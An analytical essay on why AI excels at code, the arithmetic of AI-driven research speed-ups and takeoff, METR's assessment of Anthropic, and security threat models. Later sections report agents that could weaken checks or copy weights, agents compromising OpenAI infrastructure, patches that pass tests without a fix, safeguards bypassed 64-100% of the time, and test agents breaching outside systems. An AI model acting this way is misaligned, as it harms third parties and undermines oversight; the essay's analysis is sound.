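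If training on code made a model better at everything, the lead in software would be temporary, and AI companies could improve a model's performance in other fields without working on them directly. Researchers have tested this mainly by training a model with reinforcement learning in one subject and then measuring its performance in others.

Training on code helps with mathematics in some experiments and not in others. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to reason about what programs do, and the models' average scores on mathematics tests rose by up to 5.33 percentage points. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review, reports an experiment in which training on code alone lowered mathematical reasoning by 3.31%.

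Training on mathematics seems to help with code more than training on code helps with mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice with mathematics answers made them better at picking code, while practice with code helped only slightly with mathematics. The paper attributes this to tests being a noisier signal than a check on a mathematical answer. If that is right, code is a worse subject than mathematics for teaching a model to reason, even though companies have more commercial reasons to use it.

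Some skills improve little with training in other subjects. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small model got better at mathematics, and somewhat better at science, after training in any of four subjects. Its scores on logic tests and puzzles mostly improved only when it practised logic and puzzles. A subject's apparent similarity to code is therefore a poor guide to what will transfer, because logic seems like the subject that would gain the most from programming or mathematics.

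Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran the most careful of these experiments. Earlier comparisons had changed the training questions and the marking method together, so nobody could tell which had caused a result. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 questions each, using the same training algorithm. Either a checker compared the final answer with the correct one, or a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response. The table shows three of the results.

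| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the questions included almost no programming. But training on ordinary conversation raised it by about as much, even though the reward model had no access to correct answers. When the researchers kept the mathematics questions and replaced the checker with the reward model, the programming score fell by less than two points.

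This counts against the verifiability explanation, because it suggests that automatic checking contributed little to those gains. A likely reason is that the model had already learned to program in pretraining, and almost any sensible practice brought the skill out. Most of the improvement in mathematics and code appeared with only 1,000 questions. A checker did help more on the hardest competition problems, where the model trained with it on mathematics scored 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for the one trained on chat. Reliable checks should matter most at leading companies, which train for far longer and on problems that their models can't yet solve.

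On open-ended conversation, however, the checker raised scores much less than the reward model did. General-Reasoner, which other researchers had trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions, did no better. We can therefore expect a model that gets very good at checkable work to improve somewhat at open-ended work, but not to catch up there without the right kind of practice.

### How practice can help one task and harm another

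The mixed results are easier to understand if reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to one model's training made it better at coding but didn't improve it on every task.

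Cheng and colleagues compared one model's answers to 240 questions before and after the training. The average number of different strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of its answers after training used a strategy that appeared in none of its 16 original attempts at the question. For one programming question, all 16 original attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later attempts used binary search, which is much faster. The original model may also have used binary search sometimes, since 16 attempts are too few to show everything it could do.

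They turned this into a simplified mathematical model, in which the AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Call S the set of strategies that the training favours for a new task, and M the set of strategies that work on it. If training continues until the preferences settle, with only a very weak pull back towards the original model, then

P(new model picks a strategy that works) = P₀(S and M) / P₀(S)

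where P₀ is how likely the original model was to pick a strategy in that set. Suppose that, on a new task, the original model tried algebra 30% of the time, went through the cases one by one 20% of the time and guessed from a pattern 50% of the time, and that only going through the cases works. If the training favoured both algebra and casework, the model would now pick casework 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 40% of the time, twice as often as before. If the training favoured algebra alone, it would never pick casework and would always fail.

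The calculation explains how the same practice can produce both transfer and forgetting, although real models have no neat list of strategies and real training stops long before preferences settle completely. Two models with different habits can also respond differently to the same training. Coding skill should carry over to work that rewards the same habits, such as breaking a problem into steps and testing each one, but it could hurt performance where those habits are wrong.

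The two models that Cheng and colleagues trained had only 12 and 14 billion weights, and larger models may generalise better. Epoch AI points out that AI systems have improved at puzzles from a game it keeps secret, so companies are unlikely to have trained the systems on those puzzles. Epoch AI considers it an open question whether the same holds for tasks that are hard to check.

Benchmark scores also suggest that programming is not a separate talent. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* grouped tests on which the same models tended to do well. Three tests of coding and command-line work were grouped with office tasks and chess puzzles, and others with research mathematics. The author stresses that the data are thin, because for many pairs of tests, few models had taken both. These groupings, like the general factor, may also reflect companies improving separate skills at the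 same time.

### Causes that arrive together

Software has plentiful data, easy checks and a great deal of company effort, and each tends to produce the others. Easy checks let a company generate more training data, and good results attract customers, whose money pays for more checks. Comparing software with law doesn't show which cause matters most, because law is behind on several of them at once. Mathematics has all three advantages too, so evidence from it can weaken the substrate argument but can't show which of the other explanations matters most.

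An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers would pretrain two models on the same number of tokens, one on a mixture with a lot of code and the other with different text in place of the code. They would then make two copies of each model and give one copy checked practice at programming and the other the same amount of practice at something else. Finally, they would compare the four resulting models on programming and on fields that none of them had practised. To keep company effort equal, each model would have to get the same computing budget and the same number of engineers' hours throughout.

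Testing the substrate argument would take an extra step, because researchers can't build a comparison AI that isn't software. They could invent a small system of rules and write it both as instructions for a simple computer and as the rules of a card game, keeping the examples, checks and logical structure identical. If a model that had never read any code learned the computer version faster, something about programs themselves would be helping it. If it learned both equally fast, there would be no advantage for its substrate to explain.

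The experiment would be expensive, because it needs two full pretraining runs and, as Reflection found, very small models are a poor guide to large ones. Removing the code would also be difficult, since programs appear in textbooks, forum posts and scientific papers.

Even a perfect result might not say how much of the lead belongs to each cause. Suppose the four models got these scores on a programming test:

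| | No checked practice | Checked practice |
|---|---|---|
| No code in pretraining | 2% | 4% |
| Code in pretraining | 30% | 60% |

Together, data and practice add 58 points to a model that starts with neither. If data is added first, it contributes 28 points and practice contributes the other 30. If practice is added first, it contributes only 2 points and data contributes 56. Both calculations are correct, because practice helps far more when a model already succeeds sometimes. If real training works like this, a company that builds automatic checks for a new field will get little from them until its models have trained on enough data to make a reasonable first attempt.

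## What a lead in AI research means for the speed of progress

The order in which AI acquires skills matters most for AI research, because a system that is good at research can help build a better system, which skill at drafting contracts doesn't do. Forecasters call the period in which AI speeds up its own development "takeoff", and they disagree about how fast it would go.

### The takeoff argument

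The argument for a fast takeoff has three premises:

1. AI becomes strong at AI research before it becomes strong at most other work.
2. This makes AI research go much faster.
3. Better AI arrives faster than further improvements get harder to find.

If all three are true, each round of progress brings the next one sooner, even without additional chips. A system that began with little skill outside software could then help fix its own weaknesses.

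The first premise is true of part of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Agents already write much of the code for experiments and monitor training runs, while people at OpenAI still set the priorities. Most benchmarks test software engineering, as Chan and colleagues point out, so they are weak evidence of how well AI chooses ideas. The paper cites one early test, from 2025, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks and in some cases did better than human experts.

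### When only part of the work speeds up

How much faster research goes depends heavily on the work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 10, the speedup is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if that 60% took no time, the whole would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

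Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 60 go to engineering, 20 to research judgement and 20 to waiting for experiments to run. The table shows what happens as AI takes on more of the work.

| What AI speeds up | Hours left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, 10 times | 46 | 2.2 |
| Engineering, without limit | 40 | 2.5 |
| Engineering, 10 times; judgement, 2 times | 36 | 2.8 |
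| Engineering and judgement, 10 times | 28 | 3.6 |
| Engineering and judgement, without limit | 20 | 5.0 |

Once AI has made engineering ten times as fast, doubling the speed of judgement helps more than any further gain in engineering. The table probably understates the value of judgement, since it counts only the hours people spend deciding. If better choices raise the share of experiments that lead to an improvement from one in ten to one in five, the same chips produce twice as many improvements.

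Computing power could be a tighter limit than the table suggests. If each project still needs as many experiments as before, a team that could otherwise finish 2.2 times as many projects would need to run 2.2 times as many experiments. If its chips were already fully used, the extra projects would have to wait, and the team would produce nothing more.

In practice, researchers can run smaller experiments or think harder before each one, so labour can partly replace computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for this:

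software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

With the same chips, ten times the labour multiplies progress by 10^0.55, or about 3.5, and a hundred times the labour multiplies it by about 12.6. Unlike the formula for hours, this one has no ceiling, but making up for missing chips takes enormous amounts of extra labour.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried several models of how coding fits into research and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the modelling.

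### The returns parameter

A speed-up can still fade if improvements get harder to find. Forethought, a research group that models how AI progress might accelerate, treats this as a question about a single number, r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of inputs to AI research)

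Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same performance. If efficiency quadruples when research inputs double, r is 2, because efficiency has doubled twice for one doubling of inputs.

The threshold at 1 applies when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. Doubling the research effort brings r further doublings of efficiency, which raise the effort again. Each round yields more than the one before if r is above 1, and less if r is below 1.

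In the simplest version of this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The first doubling in the table takes six months.

| r | Months for each of the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 |

When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down. With r = 2, efficiency would double infinitely many times in less than two years, so some limit outside the model would have to stop it.

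The loop is weaker if experiments need chips as well as ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the AI labour on a fixed stock of chips multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The loop would then speed up only if r exceeded 1/0.55, or about 1.8. That threshold is probably too high, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

Estimates of r may also be too high because some algorithms help mainly in large training runs, and the runs have been getting larger. Davidson's hypothetical example is mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. It might save about 10% in a small run but make a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. If a company discovers such a method and then buys far more chips, part of the gain comes from the extra chips. That part would be absent in a takeoff on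 fixed hardware.

Davidson shows how a company could correct for this, again with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match that model, a 3.3-fold gain. The company then tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 size of 10^25 operations. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, so the gain is only 2.5-fold.

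Davidson expects the correction to be small. In this example, it lowers r by about a quarter, which would leave an estimate of 2 well above the threshold of 1 but reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. The essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more sceptical of the whole method, arguing that existing estimates depend on weak data and badly specified models, and that the evidence for an r above 1 is suggestive but very uncertain. AI companies could measure r much better than outsiders can, and Davidson asks them to publish the figures.

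### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some direct evidence on the second premise came on 5 November 2026, after METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether its progress had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, lists their sources as about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

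METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks.

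Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life"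 that this could change soon.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence because it could speed up other developers. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

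The estimate matters for Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks it already has. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

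### Two other causes of the acceleration

Anthropic may simply have gained from a training method that OpenAI adopted earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's running thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models accounted for the industry's acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, when theirs was about the same size. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

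The timing fits this explanation well, though METR may have seen redacted evidence against it. Progress over the next year should help distinguish the two explanations. A one-off gain from a new kind of training would leave Anthropic progressing at a steady, higher rate, whereas the rate should keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research.

The other possible cause is research computing. METR ruled out growth in the computing used to train models, but companies also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. If AI multiplies labour and the company increases research computing by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in speed under Greenblatt's formula, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half, and that this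 doesn't depend on the exact formula.

Growth that comes from buying more chips couldn't happen in a takeoff on fixed hardware, even though AI arguably caused the growth here by giving the company a reason to buy them.

### What a doubling would require

If AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two times. Cotra's reasoning goes as follows:

1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
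2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and computing grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes that gain as 2 to 3 times, which makes the speed-up in labour 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months, the speed-up might have to be about 10 times.

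Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. But under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI speeds up at least 90% of what researchers do, and even a fourfold speed-up requires at least 75%. Shares that high are hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI can't yet handle the most important parts of training alone, or with OpenAI's internal data, in which agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

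Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, and an agent that needs occasional help can still save most of a researcher's time. But the larger the speed-up needed to explain the doubling, the more likely it is that something besides AI caused part of the doubling.

The first step also depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. If algorithms had supplied half the growth, they would need to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they had supplied 90%, about 2.1 times would be enough, and the labour speed-up in the second step would be about 4.5. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which makes METR's estimate somewhat easier to believe.

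### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Within a week of METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecast of when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches that point when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Before the assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

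The forecast starts from METR's two main numbers. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Taking 80% of the measured increase gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). AI 2027 placed that speed-up five months later. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

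The group then used several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
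| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The simple trend extrapolations leave out any further speed-up of AI progress by AI itself, which the full model includes, so their dates could be too late. The full model's date moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because AI's effect on research was growing more slowly in the runs they then kept.

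The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, so an error in either would move several dates at once. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, AI's contribution is below 1.45 times instead of 1.7. Filtering the full model also means relying on runs the group considered very unlikely three months earlier. The forecasters acknowledge they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

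Other predictions in AI 2027 overestimated the speed of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. The November forecast therefore relies heavily on a single assessment of one company.

The group had already stopped using METR's time horizon as its main guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew how long a horizon AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any horizon would be enough. They preferred to estimate the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract 1, and extrapolate the growth of the result. For example, a speed-up factor of 3 gives 2, and if that doubled every six months, the speed-up factor would be 5 after six months and 9 after a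 year.

### Open-ended research and slow institutions

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they doubt that success at easily verified tasks is much evidence of how close that automation is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones.

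Their evidence is the first results of CRUX, a series of evaluations of long, messy tasks. Leading agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. If most of the remaining work is of this kind, the ceiling in the first table will limit the effect of AI's gains in engineering.

METR's assessment doesn't contradict this, since it measured progress on well-specified tasks. The AI Futures Project expects research judgement to keep improving along its recent trend, while Kapoor and colleagues want direct measurements of open-ended research before relying on such a trend. Their demand is reasonable, though rejected papers are a strict test. An agent can speed up a company's research a great deal without being able to run a project itself, and in METR's tests of evaluation designs, AI was improving at some work that no program can check.

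Kapoor and colleagues also object that the speed of human and organisational change is likely to limit AI's effects outside AI companies more than AI's capabilities do. Even if AI makes drug discovery much faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find safe ways to shorten them. In an earlier keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

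This is a good argument against expecting the whole economy to change as fast as AI does. It is a weaker argument against a takeoff inside an AI company, where the experiments run on the company's own computers and a few people can decide to use the results. Capabilities could therefore rise very quickly in a few companies while hospitals and courts change slowly.

### Chips for training and chips for research

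The forecasts also depend on whether a shortage of chips would stop a takeoff. Kaplan's article contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time. Outside estimates of the training compute have usually been too high. If capabilities can grow this much without huge increases in training compute, a shortage of chips for the final training run might slow progress only a little.

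But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find better algorithms, and they need more of it as agents produce more ideas to test. METR found no sign that a compute shortage was holding Anthropic back, but outsiders can't examine this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic avoided a shortage by adding research chips, which would not be possible in a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips.

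Large experiments are especially hard to avoid because results from small models are a poor guide to large ones. This is partly because some algorithms help only at scale. A company could automate thousands of small experiments and still have to wait for a few expensive ones to learn which results apply to large models.

### How the cause of the lead changes the forecast

The four explanations for AI's strength in software lead to different expectations about AI research:

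| Source of the lead | Would it last? | Would it reach research judgement? | Could companies choose otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Training data | Until other fields have similar records | Possibly, with companies' private records | Partly |
| Verifiability | Until people build checks for other fields | Mainly where experiments are quick and cheap | Partly |
| Company effort | While companies keep favouring AI research | If effort is enough | Yes |

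Models have shown little special understanding of their own workings, so the substrate argument is a poor basis for a forecast. If it were right, a takeoff would be most likely to start in AI research, and companies could do little about it.

A leading company can train its models on its own records of past experiments, including the failures, which makes the data explanation less reassuring. A model trained on these records might learn some research judgement, much as the systems in the 2025 test learned to predict which idea would work. A company could choose not to train on them, but it would give up an advantage over its competitors.

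If automatic checking is the main cause, AI research should speed up quickly at first and then slow down as the remaining work becomes harder to check. Some kinds of AI research would also speed up more than others. Chan and colleagues warn that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. For example, scoring a thousand attempts to make a model more honest is much harder than scoring a thousand attempts to make it faster.

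People have the most control over the pace if the company-effort explanation is right. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, have independent auditors check the figures, and then move computing away from capabilities research. In its example, a company cuts that research's share of its computing from 64% to 19% and gives most of the difference to its customers. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a rapid takeoff by a year. A company acting alone might fall behind its rivals, so the proposal works better if several companies join and can check on one another.

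Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Each company would pause on reaching a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan considers loss useful but sees several drawbacks to limits based on it. In particular, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models better at AI research. Pachocki's proposal therefore includes other measurements.

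## What the skew means for security threat models

Limits on AI research might delay dangerous abilities, but security planners would still have to work out which ones will arrive first. They start from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and with what abilities and access. The threat model should include an AI system's capability profile because the profile changes what each attacker can do.

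### From a profile to a threat

Most serious attacks take several steps, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. Suppose a criminal group has a 90% chance of success at each of three steps (choosing a victim, hiding its tracks and collecting a ransom) but only a 10% chance at a fourth, the technical break-in. Its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. An AI system that raises the chance of a successful break-in to 80% raises the overall chance to about 58%. If the AI instead raises one of the other steps from 90% to 100%, the overall chance rises only to about 8%.

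An AI system that is very good at code is most useful to attackers who have everything they need except programmers. An intelligence agency that already has hundreds of engineers would mainly gain speed.

A skew towards code also affects which dangers arrive first. If AI is strongest at digital work with quick feedback, software attacks should come before biological weapons or long-term manipulation of institutions. Software attacks take place almost entirely on computers, where the attacker soon learns whether an attempt worked and loses little if it failed. Making a biological weapon takes skilled laboratory work and long waits for results. A plan to manipulate an institution over several years gives even less feedback.

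Even if AI helps attackers with software before it helps them with biology, the delay between the two could be short. On Scale Labs' tests, AI scored higher at the computer work in early drug discovery than at some software tasks. A person with laboratory training could supply the physical skills that an AI lacks, just as the criminal group handled its own money laundering. Planners have good reason to prepare for software attacks first, but AI's lead in coding is not evidence that they can put off preparing for biological ones.

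Risks inside AI companies also arise early. Coding agents there already have access to research code and training systems, so they wouldn't need to break in. An agent could corrupt an experiment, weaken a security check or copy a model's weights. Agents at OpenAI have already compromised its research infrastructure. A company that relies on agents to speed up its research will be tempted to give them more access.

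### Why a flaw is easier to check than a fix

One example is enough to prove that a program has a flaw. If a researcher says that strangers can read private files, a demonstration on a test computer can settle the matter in seconds. A fix has to work for everything that users or attackers might send to the program. In symbols, the two claims are:

- Flaw: ∃x such that the program is unsafe on input x.
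- Complete fix: ∀x, the program is safe on input x and still does its job.

A training program can reward a model quite reliably for finding flaws, but its reward for repairs is only as reliable as the tests, which cover only some inputs.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and left the program's other behaviour unchanged. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked some ways of exploiting a flaw but missed others, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

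Six difficult flaws are too few to show how well AI repairs ordinary ones. The experiment also included prompts with wrong or incomplete information, and newer models may do better. Still, the failures resemble those in SpecBench, where agents passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

A correct fix also protects nobody until users install it. Open-source projects often publish the repaired code before the update reaches users, and attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on six recent releases of the Firefox browser. A freely downloadable AI model produced working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Real attackers also favour known flaws. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, Google's threat researchers think attackers may find it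 easier to analyse published fixes with AI than to discover new flaws.

### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, the security company that made the count, believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Many of the flaws had already existed in old code.

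Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that attackers have exploited about 1.4% of published flaws, or 1,363 so far this year, and that this share has stayed stable. Because the total has doubled, a stable share means about twice as many exploited flaws. The share may also rise, because attackers need time to exploit newly published flaws. In the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025.

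Other catalogues show slower growth in attacks. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco Talos found a 105% rise in recorded flaws but only a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited ones. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the yearly rate. The catalogues use different standards, so their totals differ about tenfold. All of them show attackers exploiting more flaws than before, but the rate of growth varies between them.

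Repairs are much harder to count. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April so that selected organisations could use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. The table shows the project's public figures from 2 November, which VulnCheck analysed and Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
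| Found, according to Anthropic | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

The fixed flaws make up 0.6% of those Anthropic says it found and 4% of the valid ones in the ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more flaws since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. At that rate, maintainers would need more than 50 years to clear the reports they already have.

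That projection is too gloomy, because the ledger leaves out a lot of repair work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. When Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find and fix a flaw in its own products, the fix doesn't have to appear in the ledger. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many flaws have been repaired, but they show a shortage of people to check the findings. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000.

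Even discovery is harder to verify than a single example suggests. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed as minor. A program can misbehave in a way that no attacker could use, and judging whether an attacker could use it takes knowledge of how people run the program. Curl is a single project that many experts have already searched, so the proportion of genuine flaws may be higher elsewhere, but each false report still takes up a volunteer's time.

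### How long a restricted model gives defenders

Anthropic limited access to Mythos so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. How long that head start lasts depends largely on how soon there is a similar open-weight model, which anyone could download. Once someone is running a private copy, its developer can't withdraw it or block dangerous requests.

In August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model used in the Firefox experiments. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can also build complete attacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but others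 have also found a fairly short gap in ability.

On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, the open model GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

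Half a year is short compared with the life of many computer systems. Suppose a bank needs 12 months to replace its payment software, and open models stay six months behind closed ones. When the bank finishes, attackers will be able to download a model as good as the best closed model will be six months from now. A threat model based on what attackers can download today would be out of date before the new system went into use.

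### Skilled agents with poor judgement

A threat model usually lists people who intend to do harm. In several tests in 2026, AI agents attacked real systems outside the exercise, although nobody had asked them to.

Anthropic assessed four such incidents in September. In each, testers asked a Claude model to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target, a common test of cyber skill. They told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The agents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time and got into systems belonging to outside organisations.

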